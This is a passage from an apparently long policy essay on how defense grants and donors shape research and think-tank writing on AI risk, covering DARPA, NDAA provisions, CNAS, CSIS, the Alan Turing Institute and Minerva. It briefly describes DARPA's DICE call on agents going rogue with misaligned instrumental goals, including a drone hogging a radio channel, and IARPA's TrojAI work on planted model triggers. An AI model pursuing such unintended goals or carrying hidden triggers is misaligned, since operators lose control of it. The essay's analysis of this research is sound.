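A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won a defense grant with those who narrowly missed one, looking at what both groups wrote about AI risk before and after the decision. Outsiders can't easily run this test because agencies don't normally publish losing proposals or their scores.

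Grants could affect how AI risks are ranked even if they never change anyone's mind. If there is plenty of money for research on teams of military drones and little for research on, say, the use of AI in welfare offices, universities will train more people who understand drones. A congressional committee will then find an expert on drones more easily than one on AI in welfare offices. This seems the most plausible way for grants to affect risk rankings, although the solicitations alone cannot confirm it.

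Security studies, the academic field concerned with war and strategy, has a longer history with such money. From the Second World War into the 1960s, US intelligence agencies secretly funded university research, mostly at Princeton and Yale. In the 1970s and 1980s, private foundations became the main funders of university work on arms control. The Defense Department returned in 2008 with Minerva, a program that typically spent $15 million to $20 million a year until the department ended it. Critics feared the money would distort what scholars chose to study.

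The political scientist Jason Lyall used a Minerva grant to study air strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq. He found that insurgents attacked more often and more lethally near places that aircraft had bombed. Although this finding reflected poorly on air strikes, some listeners told him after one of his talks that such predictable attacks could help the Air Force choose targets. They offered him newer data if he would run his analysis in near-real time, but he declined. The grant had not dictated his conclusion, but people on the military side saw a use for it that he had not intended.

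Private funders also influenced which questions scholars studied. In 2015, staff at the MacArthur Foundation told two researchers who wanted to continue a project on nuclear disarmament to work instead on nuclear "stability at low numbers." Comparing defense-funded researchers with foundation-funded ones therefore would not show what scholars would do if left alone.

### Research on AI that goes wrong

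Defense and intelligence agencies also pay for research on how AI fails, which complicates the idea that their money draws attention away from such problems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a call for AI that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software follows explicit logical rules. One aim is to let people follow the logic behind a system's answers. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, has a program called TrojAI for detecting hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in an AI model. TrojAI addresses sabotage, which is a different problem from misalignment.

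DICE does explicitly address misalignment. DARPA wants its groups of agents to withstand members "going rogue by developing instrumental goals misaligned with mission." An instrumental goal is a goal an agent adopts as a means to something else. For instance, a drone searching for a target might learn to hog the radio channel because this helps it search, which would cut off its teammates. In another version of the notice, DARPA also wants controls on each agent that keep the whole group aligned. G2Xchange (2026), a site that lists government contracts, shows documents for the call posted in June 2026, so DARPA's calls still covered misalignment five months after Hegseth's memo.

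DARPA lists rogue agents alongside broken communication links, conflicting information and agents that fail or fall to an enemy. All of these could stop a mission, and DARPA treats them as engineering problems to solve on the way to a working system. In its own call for research, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, expresses a broader concern that misaligned behavior could spread quickly across millions of users while the models remain hard to interpret.

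The difference in motive may not matter much for the methods. A technique that stops agents in a drone team from developing their own goals might also work on agents that handle a company's email. A goal "misaligned with mission" is one the operators did not intend, so DARPA funds misalignment research as the term is usually defined.

The motive matters more when safety and military usefulness conflict. One possible response to the danger of rogue agents is to avoid building large autonomous groups of agents for war. A researcher working on DICE can hold that view, but a proposal based on it would be unlikely to win a DICE grant, because the program exists to build such groups. Widder and colleagues found the same priorities in a 2022 DARPA call on machine learning and reasoning, where officials described trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy." NSCAI's commissioners had made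 a similar case for reliability in 2021.

Safety researchers sometimes do the steering themselves. AI Forge is a joint program of DARPA, the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* was posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. It invited universities to respond to a request for information and presented the program as a way to get alignment research into government and military use. Someone who expects the military to adopt AI quickly anyway has good reason to want that, whatever they think of the race with China.

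### What Congress required of the Pentagon

Congress has asked the department for more caution than Hegseth did. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, took effect three weeks before his memo and includes several sections on AI safety.

Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA covers AI systems the Defense Department already uses or wants to buy (full text in ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). It requires a team under the department's chief AI officer to write a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, including testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. But the team's stated purpose also includes enabling the "rapid development or procurement" of AI models. Systems used only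 for research don't count as major systems, so a university prototype isn't subject to this assessment until the military puts it to use.

Some of the pressure for these rules came from outside the defense world. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation takes some credit in *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* for keeping Section 1533 in the act during the final House-Senate negotiations.

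Section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, including measures of safety, fairness and lawfulness, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. It names machine translation and the detection and recognition of objects as common uses. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* points out that a model that misreads a foreign language might lead an agency to treat the wrong person as a security threat. That harm is real, and some of the people affected may live in the United States, but it has little to do with AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

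Section 1535 comes closest to addressing misalignment. It creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defense officials, who must plan for AI more advanced than today's, including AGI. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists six duties for the committee, two of them mainly about what America's adversaries might do with AI. Another is to develop a strategy that covers human decision-making, preventing misuse and people's ability to override an AI system, though the override appears in a passage on how AI will affect military commanders.

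None of the three sections uses the word "alignment." Congress seems to have regarded testing and human control mainly as conditions for the military to use AI well, though the steering committee could go further. The committee's report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part. That part should give outsiders a better idea of whether senior officials see losing control of AI as a danger in itself.

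Hegseth's board cannot waive Section 1533, because it has no power to waive requirements set by law. But the department writes the framework, and Kraus warned that it might put less emphasis on safety than the act's wording suggests. A House subcommittee's draft for the 2027 act, published by the House Armed Services Committee, includes a section titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework." In November 2026 the department renamed the chief AI officer's organization the "Super Intelligence Office," although Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission stays the same.

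Staffing is a more practical problem for the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. By February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorized positions, according to a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

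## How funders influence what think-tank analysts write

Think tanks seldom publish the terms of their grants, so nobody can search them the way Widder and colleagues searched the Pentagon's calls for proposals. Donor lists also reveal little about how funders influence analysts. When the Quincy Institute's magazine, Responsible Statecraft (2021), surveyed the nuclear-weapons industry's gifts to think tanks, the writers admitted that they did not know how the money had affected the work.

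Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, of Sciences Po in Paris, asked the people involved about funders' influence. Their article, *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), is about nuclear weapons policy, but their sample includes CSIS, RAND and Brookings, which all now advise governments on AI.

The researchers chose think tanks from a 2017 University of Pennsylvania ranking, taking the top 40 in foreign policy and the top 40 in defense. The lists overlapped, leaving 53. The researchers dropped seven because they could not find enough information about the donors, and one because it works only on corruption. They checked the remaining 45 for funding from companies that build or maintain nuclear weapon systems and from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence.

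Egeland and Pelopidas report that all 45 think tanks had such money. By their percentages, 58 percent listed companies as donors, 91 percent listed governments and 56 percent listed both. These figures account for only 42 of the 45, perhaps because some state-run institutes list no donations. The figure for governments is less striking than it looks because their list of 39 governments includes every NATO member, Japan and Australia. Even a gift from the Danish embassy counts.

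In 2020 and 2021 the two researchers interviewed nine current or former think-tank staff and four grant managers, who had worked for two governments, a defense contractor and a foundation. They picked some interviewees at random and found others through earlier interviewees' suggestions, a method that can overrepresent people with similar complaints. They say they wanted only to identify ways money might affect research and did not intend the sample to be representative.

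Egeland and Pelopidas also had no comparison group. An analyst who lives on foundation grants, or a professor hoping for tenure, might admit to just as much caution. Egeland and Pelopidas accordingly say that their evidence makes the influence of funding plausible but doesn't prove it. Yet they also suggest that readers should treat think tanks with large donations from interested parties as public relations operations. Thirteen interviews are not enough to support that. In a shorter essay, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, they are more generous and write that they value and rely on the work of many of these institutions.

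### What funders say they want

Some donors want good analysis, while others openly want something else. A sponsorship manager at a company that helps make nuclear weapons told Egeland and Pelopidas that one of the company's main reasons for funding think tanks was to improve its "brand." The manager was "not that interested in the research and analysis they produce" and read academic journals for that. The manager also hoped that a think tank with the company's money would hesitate to contradict its interests.

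A former grant manager at the foreign ministry of a country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons said the ministry wanted to promote "a certain way of thinking." In practice this meant supporting cautious, step-by-step arms control and avoiding the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Another, from the defense ministry of a nuclear-armed state, said that funding potential critics was a good option for a government that didn't want a debate.

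One interviewee said that funders sometimes cared very little about the research and wanted a place to meet people. AI offers plenty of opportunities to do so. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm and defense contractor, sponsored The Atlantic magazine's festival in 2019. Booz Allen's summary of the event describes military officials, policymakers and technology leaders discussing how the United States compares with its competitors. At the 2025 Reagan defense forum, the firm's chief executive, Horacio Rozanski, appeared on a panel about using AI for an advantage over China. The other panelists were another chief executive, an investor, the Pentagon's research chief and the admiral commanding US forces in the Indo-Pacific (transcript, Reagan Foundation, *Deterrence by Design*, 2025).

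A company that funds a think tank to benefit from its reputation and associate with its people has some reason not to interfere with the research. If everyone knew that the company dictated the think tank's conclusions, the think tank's good name would be much less useful to the company.

### Censorship

The most direct form of influence is censorship, in which a donor, or a manager acting on the donor's behalf, suppresses a piece of work. A former senior researcher at a leading think tank told Egeland and Pelopidas that the director had cancelled the researcher's entire project, citing pressure from its main funder. The researcher resigned. The think tank had earlier cancelled a long-planned event at the same funder's request.

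Another interviewee said that early in their career, managers had told them not to work on their area of expertise because a large funder found it controversial. Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that direct censorship is relatively rare. Because the interviewees are anonymous, outsiders cannot check their accounts against the donors'.

Outsiders rarely get to read the correspondence between a think tank and its donor, but they did in 2017, after hackers stole emails from the account of Yousef al-Otaiba, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ambassador in Washington. The Intercept's *Hacked Emails Show UAE Building Close Relationship With D.C. Think Tanks* (2017) describes how the UAE paid CNAS $250,000 for a study of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries that restricts exports of missiles and large drones. The Obama administration had refused to sell the UAE some weapons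 because of this agreement.

In June 2016 Michèle Flournoy, co-founder and chief executive of CNAS, sent the ambassador a proposal to study what the UAE would gain and lose by joining the agreement, and asked whether it was "what you had in mind." They agreed on the price in July, with the second payment due halfway through the project. CNAS sent him the private study the following February, and he passed it on to senior officials at home. In May the ambassador wrote to thank CNAS, saying the study would "help push the debate in the right direction" and that some drone manufacturers wanted a similar conclusion.

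In June 2017 CNAS published a paper that reached the same conclusions. The paper argued that the United States was hurting its own interests by being reluctant to sell drones, partly because the countries it refused were buying them from China.

These emails show that a government paid for research on a question it cared about and liked the answer. In the messages The Intercept quotes, the ambassador never asks for a different conclusion or softer wording, so they are evidence that the donor influenced the topic, but not that it pressured the authors. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) went further in *In Victory for Lobbyists, Trump Administration Loosens Drone Export Rules*, writing that the UAE "had direct influence over the final product." Paul Kerr, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, described the UAE's aim more accurately when he told POGO it was "agenda setting."

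CNAS told The Intercept that its scholars had expressed their own views, that the money also supported a drone project already under way, and that CNAS had taken nothing from the UAE before 2016. One could test for the funding's influence by comparing what CNAS scholars wrote about drone exports before the summer of 2016 with the 2017 paper. If their opinion had not changed, the UAE paid for them to do more work on the subject and perhaps reach a wider audience. Neither The Intercept nor POGO made the comparison.

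Their opinion was not unusual in Washington. CSIS had argued in 2015 that the agreement was too broad and kept allies from buying drones. POGO found that CSIS had received at least $2.1 million in 2014 and 2015 from the UAE and two weapons makers, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, who had directed a task force on US drone policy, warned that selling drones to countries at war was dangerous. In 2020 the Trump administration loosened the rules.

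CNAS also cited its policy on intellectual independence, under which it accepts each contribution on the written condition that it keeps full control over anything the money pays for. If a donor demanded a rewrite, CNAS could point to that condition and refuse, so the policy does protect against the crudest kind of censorship.

The letter doesn't cover the choice of subject, though. CNAS states in the same guidelines that it spends donors' money "in accordance with their wishes," and it advertises to companies that its corporate partners "shape strategic policy conversations." The letter also protects the institution from the donor but doesn't protect an analyst from the institution, so it would not have helped the researcher whose own director cancelled the project.

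### Self-censorship

All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to Egeland and Pelopidas that they had censored themselves, and all nine thought self-censorship was a problem in their field. One, when asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, answered "all the time." Another, who studied disarmament in a nuclear-armed country, tended to avoid the most controversial questions.

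It is easy to guess what a nuclear-weapons contractor would not want analysts to write. Guessing is harder with AI, because funders' interests differ more from one risk to another. A company that sells AI to armed forces would presumably dislike a proposal to ban autonomous weapons, or evidence that its product fails in the field. It might not welcome a recommendation for long independent testing before purchase. A defense ministry has similar reasons to dislike work on civilians killed after a targeting system made a mistake, or on a treaty that would limit its weapons.

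It isn't obvious that misalignment belongs on this list, since DARPA pays for research on it and a contractor can sell reliability as a feature. In a written statement to the Senate, Rozanski said that competition between great powers "demands speed in the adoption of AI" and, in the same paragraph, promoted Booz Allen's "trusted AI solutions." Such a company does have reason to fear the conclusion that the military should wait. An analyst worried about funding could therefore write freely about systems that act against their operators' instructions, as long as the recommendation was to build better ones.

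Domestic harms are a more sensitive subject for a think tank when its funder's products might cause them. The defense contractor Palantir, for instance, has faced criticism over privacy. A think tank it funds might hesitate to study surveillance software but not AI's effect on unemployment.

Self-censorship is hard to identify in published work. In April 2025, CNAS (2025) advised the US government to promote American AI abroad while "focusing less on risks," and to pursue international norms on AI safety "more discreetly" than those on military AI. A suspicious reader could take this as caution on behalf of contractors, who give CNAS a good deal of money. But CNAS also wanted the government to expand its diplomacy on AI safety, and may have thought this wording was the best way to get a hearing from an administration that had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on its first day.

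The output of CSIS's Artificial Intelligence program is mixed as well. CSIS writes in the program's introduction that "the race for AI dominance" will determine who shapes the global order. In December 2025, however, the program published a commentary that blamed the Pentagon's trouble with AI on poor evaluation, and another that defended state AI laws, which the Trump administration wanted to discourage. So CSIS's analysts were willing to criticize the government. Still, neither piece takes up the topics a contractor would most dislike. The Pentagon could evaluate AI better and still buy just as much of it, and the title of the piece on state laws refers to American "technology leadership."

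The same difficulty arises with Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield. Responsible Statecraft pointed out that CSIS had praised the idea, and that a CSIS missile expert, Tom Karako, had called it "absolutely overdue." Lockheed Martin and four other contractors in CSIS's top donor category are eligible for contracts on the shield. But the Missile Defense Agency has declared thousands of companies eligible, so one would expect CSIS's large defense donors to be among them.

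This case shows only agreement between CSIS and its donors. Responsible Statecraft offers no evidence that a donor asked for the praise or that anyone at CSIS withheld doubts. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* page also lists an event on strategic stability, a commentary on whether the shield might create instability, and a piece in which Karako urged the government to loosen its "gag order" on the subject.

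AEI, which also has funding from Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, published an estimate that a shield as ambitious as the one Trump described would cost $3.6 trillion, according to Medill News Service. Trump had put the cost at $175 billion. AEI's higher estimate makes the program harder for its supporters to defend, but it is perhaps less of a problem for the companies that would be paid to build the shield.

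Responsible Statecraft also gives a lot of weight to an Al Jazeera interview in which a journalist asked Mark Massa, a deputy director at the Atlantic Council, how the think tank could separate itself from the interests of the weapons companies that fund it. Massa was silent for ten seconds and then failed to answer. His response is embarrassing, but plenty of honest people would answer that question badly on camera.

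#### Many donors and core support

Think tanks often reply that no single donor gives enough to influence their work. On Think Tanks, an organization that studies the sector, surveyed 297 think tanks in 95 countries. Most relied on their largest donor for 30 percent of their income or less, but a fifth got at least 80 percent from one source. Estefanía Terán Valdez presented these results at a February 2025 panel, which the Quincy Institute published as *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025).

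A think tank with many donors can more easily withstand the loss of one. This helps less when the donors want the same thing, and one of Egeland and Pelopidas's interviewees said that on their topic "all the funders have broadly the same view." One analyst thought that having a variety of donors increased their freedom, but another said that donors with conflicting interests forced them to dilute an argument into a banal consensus. Even a donation that makes up a small share of the think tank's budget can matter a great deal to an analyst whose salary or report depends on it.

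Terán Valdez argued that the form of funding affects independence more than its source. Short projects leave analysts little time to develop their own questions, while core support lets them do so. This is a good argument for core support as protection against donors who want to set the agenda, but core support protects analysts less from anxiety about renewal. One analyst told Egeland and Pelopidas about feeling somewhat secure because the think tank's main funder could not easily withdraw its money, even though the two institutions had close ties. An analyst might be freer with a five-year grant from a donor that has a stake in the research than with a yearly gift from a neutral donor.

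### Perspective filtering

Egeland and Pelopidas think that perspective filtering, in which funders affect the debate by choosing whom to pay, matters most. They reason that censorship is rare and that self-censorship affects only people who already disagree with a funder. Filtering affects who works in the field. A think tank may hire people whose views suit its donors, a team with a well-funded subject may grow while others shrink, and whole institutes may close for lack of money. One interviewee said that a funder who decides the questions doesn't need to "provide the answers as well" to control the debate.

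At the Quincy Institute panel, Pelopidas argued that if a think tank hires analysts because they already agree with its funders, their sincerity doesn't show that the funding had no effect. He accepted that analysts usually believe what they write, which is a common defense of think tanks.

In one interview, filtering looks much like a commercial service. An analyst said their think tank had organized a series of seminars with a weapons manufacturer. When the analyst asked what the company was getting out of it, the manager gave no clear answer. The think tank then published a report recommending that the military buy one of the company's products. The think tank need not have censored anyone if it assigned the report to people who liked the product.

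#### Booz Allen and CSIS

The best documented example in AI dates from 2017, in the first months of the American debate about a race. After China published its national AI plan that year, Booz Allen and CSIS produced a sponsored article in The Atlantic. They wrote that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the coming contest to the space race, as Transformer recounts.

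The following March, CSIS launched a report that Booz Allen had paid for and three Booz Allen employees had helped write. The invitation, CSIS's *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* (2018), begins with almost the same sentence about a precipice. In the report, also titled *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States*, Crumpler, Kinnucan and colleagues argued that the country needed a coordinated strategy to avoid being "left behind." Three months later, Rozanski said that the United States risked falling behind without a "national strategy," according to Bloomberg's *Booz Allen's Chief Warns U.S. of a 'Close Race' With China*.

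There is no sign that Booz Allen pressured CSIS, and it had little need to. Its employees helped write the report, so nobody had to guess what the company wanted. The arrangement let Booz Allen make its argument under the name of a respected think tank. CSIS disclosed the sponsorship, so an attentive reader could have given the report less weight.

CSIS usually states, for example in *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021), that it takes no specific policy positions and that the views in a publication are solely the authors'. This normally separates the analysis from the donors, but it can't do so when some of the authors work for the donor.

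Booz Allen's money supported both race framing and a call for safety standards in the same report, which does not fit the simplest suspicion about funding. Defense One's *Needed* (2018) says the report recommended a federal role in setting safety and ethics standards. Josh Elliot, one of the Booz Allen authors, told Defense One that military uses should for now stick to narrow and often tedious analysis instead of true autonomy.

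The race framing also did not come from one contractor alone. Technology companies soon made the same argument for their own reasons, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) attributes much of the lobbying to them. Rozanski still held his view in December 2025, when he told The Washington Times (2025), "This is a race."

#### Commissions with sponsors at the table

The Atlantic Council's commission on defense innovation shows filtering on a larger scale. Palantir sponsored it, and Booz Allen was its "Foundational Sponsor." Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons firms, donors tied to industry-friendly Atlantic Council report* (2023) found that all nine of the commission's "industry commissioners" came from companies that had given the council money the year before, between $810,000 and $1,625,000 in total, and that eight of the nine companies also sponsored the commission.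 The Atlantic Council's interim report (2023) lists Booz Allen's head of AI, Steven Escaravage, and a senior vice president of Palantir among the commissioners.

After the interim report appeared, 13 executives of Pentagon contractors signed a letter endorsing it. They focused on four of its ten sections, all of which would bring their companies business. This suggests that the sponsors did not dictate the whole report, although they could have dictated the other six sections without caring much about them.

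A spokesman for the council told Responsible Statecraft that it was proud to have included industry and had sought the commissioners' practical knowledge, but that the authors alone decided what the report said. That may well be true. The commissioners agreed with the recommendations and had a good opportunity to influence them, but without the drafts, an outsider can't tell whether they did.

An older document shows a donor's purpose more clearly. In 2014 the Atlantic Council worked with the delivery company FedEx to promote a trade deal that would have benefited the company. A paper outlining the partnership listed among its aims to "[p]reempt potential criticisms" that the deal would help only big business. The two partners had settled in advance what the work should achieve, rather than merely agreeing afterward. The partnership had nothing to do with defense or AI, and it doesn't show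 that the council treated its weapons donors the same way.

The council set up the commission to help the Pentagon adopt new technology faster, and that assignment probably mattered more than any sentence in the commission's report. The Atlantic Council's *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare Final Report* (2025) describes a second commission, which was asked to remove obstacles to the Pentagon's adoption of advanced software. The Atlantic Council's list of commissioners for that one also includes Escaravage, along with executives of the defense companies Saab and Peraton. A member of either commission who thought the military was adopting AI too quickly would have had to argue against the commission's purpose.

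The usual safeguards do little to limit funders' influence over which questions analysts study. A policy on editorial control applies only once a project exists, and diverse donors help only if some of them will pay for work on the opposite question. Disclosure at least lets readers see who paid. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years on the staff of the conservative Bradley Foundation, told the Quincy panel that a think tank's funding was "relevant, but not dispositive."

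Hartmann also said that disclosure can reinforce filtering. Foundations usually ask applicants who else supports them, and staff at his foundation were reassured by other funders' names. An institute that already has respectable donors may find the next grant easier to get than one with an unpopular question and no donors to list.

Egeland and Pelopidas judged that money from funders who want to abolish nuclear weapons was minuscule by comparison, so almost all the filtering ran in one direction. AI, however, has large philanthropic funders who worry about its risks, and some of their money goes to the same think tanks that contractors support. For example, support from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, made possible a November 2025 report on AI preparedness by CNAS (2025). Contractors can pay for more work on the questions they like, but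 they can't stop Washington think tanks from studying a question that someone else is willing to fund.

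## What happens when a funder threatens or withdraws support

Agreement between a think tank and its donors is weak evidence that funding influenced its research, since donors may choose think tanks that already share their views. An outsider can test for influence better by comparing the research before and after a funder threatens or withdraws support. If the research shifts soon afterward, the funder's original choice of recipient can't explain the shift.

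Other things change at the same time, though. Suppose an institute published ten papers a year on surveillance while a defense contractor supported it, and fifteen a year after the contractor left. If a similar institute that never took the contractor's money went from ten to thirteen over the same period, three of the five extra papers probably reflect growing interest in surveillance, and the contractor's departure may explain the other two. But Britain has only one national AI institute, and the Pentagon had only one Office of Net Assessment. Without a similar institute for comparison, researchers have to rely on the order of events and on what else was happening.

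Open threats are also unusual, because a funder that already gets what it wants has no need to make them. The sponsorship manager, for example, hoped that tact would make think tanks with the company's money hesitate to contradict it. The institutions that are threatened are probably those whose work had moved furthest from what the funder wanted, so the changes that follow may be larger than in an ordinary funding relationship.

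### The Alan Turing Institute

David Cameron's government set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as Britain's national institute for data science, and the institute added AI two years later. Its researchers worked mainly on the environment, health and national security, and later also on responsible AI and ethics. In 2024 the Conservative government gave it £100 million. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state body that distributes research money, published *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, in which a UKRI official described the government's support as "long-term core funding."

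In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the new Labour government's science and technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chairman. He wanted the institute to prioritize defense, national security and "sovereign capabilities," meaning AI that Britain itself controls, and he suggested replacing some of its leaders. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that he made further investment conditional on the institute delivering this vision and said its long-term funding might be reviewed the next year. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as writing that "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented." The letter was far more explicit than anything the UAE's ambassador wrote to CNAS in the hacked emails.

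The institute could hardly refuse its main funder, the government. According to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*, staff complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, which regulates British charities, and warned that losing the £100 million could lead to the institute's collapse. Core support, which is supposed to protect an institution's freedom, gave the funder more power in this case, because a threat to the core grant put every program at risk.

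In its reply, the institute agreed to do more defense work. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* reports that the institute also said it would continue work on the environment and healthcare where this served the government's missions and "the interests of our philanthropic and private funders." Its other donors therefore gave it at least a reason to keep some of its older subjects.

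#### Projects the institute was already cutting

By the autumn of 2025 the institute had closed, completed or spun out (moved into separate organizations) 78 research projects. Computer Weekly attributes this to Kyle's letter, but the institute had planned to end about that many before he sent it. In March its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced a "much more focused agenda". In April, three months before the letter, its chief scientist said it would continue only 22 of its 104 projects, which meant ending 82, slightly more than had ended by the autumn. Unless the government was already pressing the institute in private, Kyle's letter can have influenced at most which projects survived and what the institute took on next.

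The institute was also in trouble for other reasons. A UKRI review in 2024 found that its governance and leadership needed to change, and at the end of that year 93 staff signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leaders. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) blamed the crisis on the institute's own record, citing complaints from researchers and former staff that it had little effect on British AI and had failed to prepare the government for major developments in technology. On this view, the institute was performing poorly, and Kyle chose defense as its new purpose because defense was already a government priority.

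The government may also have had an accounting motive. Shortly before the letter, Prime Minister Keir Starmer had committed Britain to NATO's target of spending 5 percent of national income on defense by 2035, including up to 1.5 percent on security-related investment. When the BBC asked whether the government's money for the institute would now count, Downing Street replied that the 1.5 percent would include "investments that raise the overall resilience of our society." The reply did not confirm that the money would count, but it would be easier to count if the institute focused on defense than if it studied subjects like romance scams, which one of its recent reports covered.

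#### New leaders and a new mission

The institute's new work is mostly about protection. It started a program to defend energy, transport and utilities against cyberattacks and planned closer partnerships with the military and intelligence agencies on AI security and threat assessment. Its board asked a former Royal Air Force officer, Blythe Crawford, how the institute could best support the government's ambitions for AI in defense and intelligence.

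Senior staff also changed. Two professors who had long directed a program to help the public sector use AI quit in July 2025, and Innes stepped down in September. The new head, George Williamson, previously ran the government unit that builds devices for Britain's spy agencies. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that Williamson made "national resilience" the institute's main focus. He also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some people in the industry assign to AI wiping out humanity.

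This case fits the suspicion that security funding lowers the priority of misalignment. A year after a government demanded defense work, the institute had a leader, Williamson, who came from the intelligence world and doubted the most extreme estimates of AI risk. But there is no sign that Williamson ever thought otherwise. At least part of the government's influence on the institute came through a change in who worked there, and a study of whether individual experts changed their minds would miss that part.

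Williamson's view of foreign danger also doesn't fit race framing very well. He was worried about dependence on American companies after the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. He said Britain should have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission, and that it could build smaller models without copying the leading labs. In the BBC's report on Kyle's letter, the phrase "an AI arms race against our adversaries" came from Louis Mosley, head of the British arm of Palantir, which has supplied software to the armed forces. Mosley welcomed the letter, but the government had made the threat.

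The money came from Kyle's science department and UKRI, both civilian bodies, so it was not national-security funding in the usual sense. A government can evidently turn an AI institute toward defense without using the defense budget. A study that counted only payments from defense ministries and contractors would miss this case.

In April 2026, after another review, UKRI judged the Alan Turing Institute's value for money and its fit with national strategy "not yet satisfactory." UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommends a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core" and bringing back outside scientific advice, which might give researchers some protection from a minister's preferences. The institute had until September to develop a plan with UKRI's support. On November 30, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute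 making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress." The institute has survived, with defense and security much closer to the center of its work than in 2024.

#### Domestic harms and misalignment

Work on domestic harms probably shrank. According to the Alan Turing Institute's list of policy impacts, in 2024 its researchers were surveying the public about misinformation and election deepfakes, and the Council of Europe adopted their method for assessing AI's risks to human rights. Such work is harder to justify under a mission focused on defense, although Williamson's plan includes spotting disinformation from foreign states.

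It is hard to tell how much work has been lost, because the figure of 78 includes projects that finished or continued elsewhere and isn't broken down by subject. The Alan Turing Institute's homepage has featured the new infrastructure mission alongside research on children's rights and housing markets. A member of the House of Lords asked how the government would keep the new cyber-defense program from affecting funding for other AI research. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records that the minister, Baroness Lloyd, referred to Kyle's proposals to shift the institute toward security and defense and said the changes would build on its existing strengths.

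Misalignment had not been one of the institute's main subjects, so there was little misalignment research to lose. Britain tests the most powerful AI models at a different body, the AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than the Turing's 2024 grant. The government justified its AI package by citing cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats," so not all of the money will go to misalignment. Still, ministers were paying for more tests of dangerous AI while they pushed the Turing toward defense, so the Turing alone is a misleading guide to which risks the British government takes seriously.

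### The end of Minerva

The Pentagon went beyond threats and closed programs. The first was Minerva, the social-science program that had paid for Jason Lyall's study of air strikes. Its last call for proposals, *Department of Defense Minerva Research Initiative’s University Research Announcement*, set a deadline of February 28, 2025, for full applications. Two days later, Science magazine reported that the Pentagon was cutting the program, according to Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs*. Minerva's website, with its reports on past and current projects, soon went offline.

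The U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025) gives two reasons for "scrapping its social science research portfolio": saving money and concentrating on technologies needed for defense. But Minerva cost very little by military standards.

Politics explains the choice of cancelled projects better than the budget does. Most of the examples collected by FreeGovInfo, a site about access to government information, concern climate and migration, such as a study of vulnerability to climate hazards in the African Sahel. Neither subject was popular with the Trump administration. But the Pentagon's lack of interest in social science was not new, as it had already made cuts to the field in 2020 as the war on terror wound down, according to WGBH (2020).

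A desire to promote the idea of an AI race explains very little about why the Pentagon closed the Minerva program. Minerva officials had written in 2020 that the world was in a race to develop AI, so the Pentagon gave up one of its ways of spreading that idea when it closed the program. Any loss to AI research probably fell on studies of how AI affects politics and society, since work on misalignment in software had other sponsors in the Pentagon, including DARPA.

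Minerva's closure is a better natural experiment on individual researchers than the Turing case, because the Pentagon ended the whole program at once and so can't have been punishing any one scholar for an opinion about AI. If defense money had been keeping Minerva's researchers quiet, those who write about AI should have become more critical of military AI after March 2025 than similar scholars who never had a grant. Somebody could check this by comparing the two groups' publications.

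In their first reactions, Lyall and Nicholas Evans, another researcher affected by the closure, still defended research in terms that a defense official could accept. Lyall called the decision "short-sighted and harmful to U.S. national security." Evans wrote in an opinion piece, *Save the Minerva Research Initiative*, that free scientific inquiry promotes "American health, wealth and security" (Evans 2025). These reactions don't suggest that the two had been waiting to speak freely. They may believe what they said, as Lyall's unflattering findings about air strikes suggest that he was not afraid of his funder. Or they may have hoped to get the program back, in which case they still had a reason to be cautious after losing the grant.

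### The Office of Net Assessment

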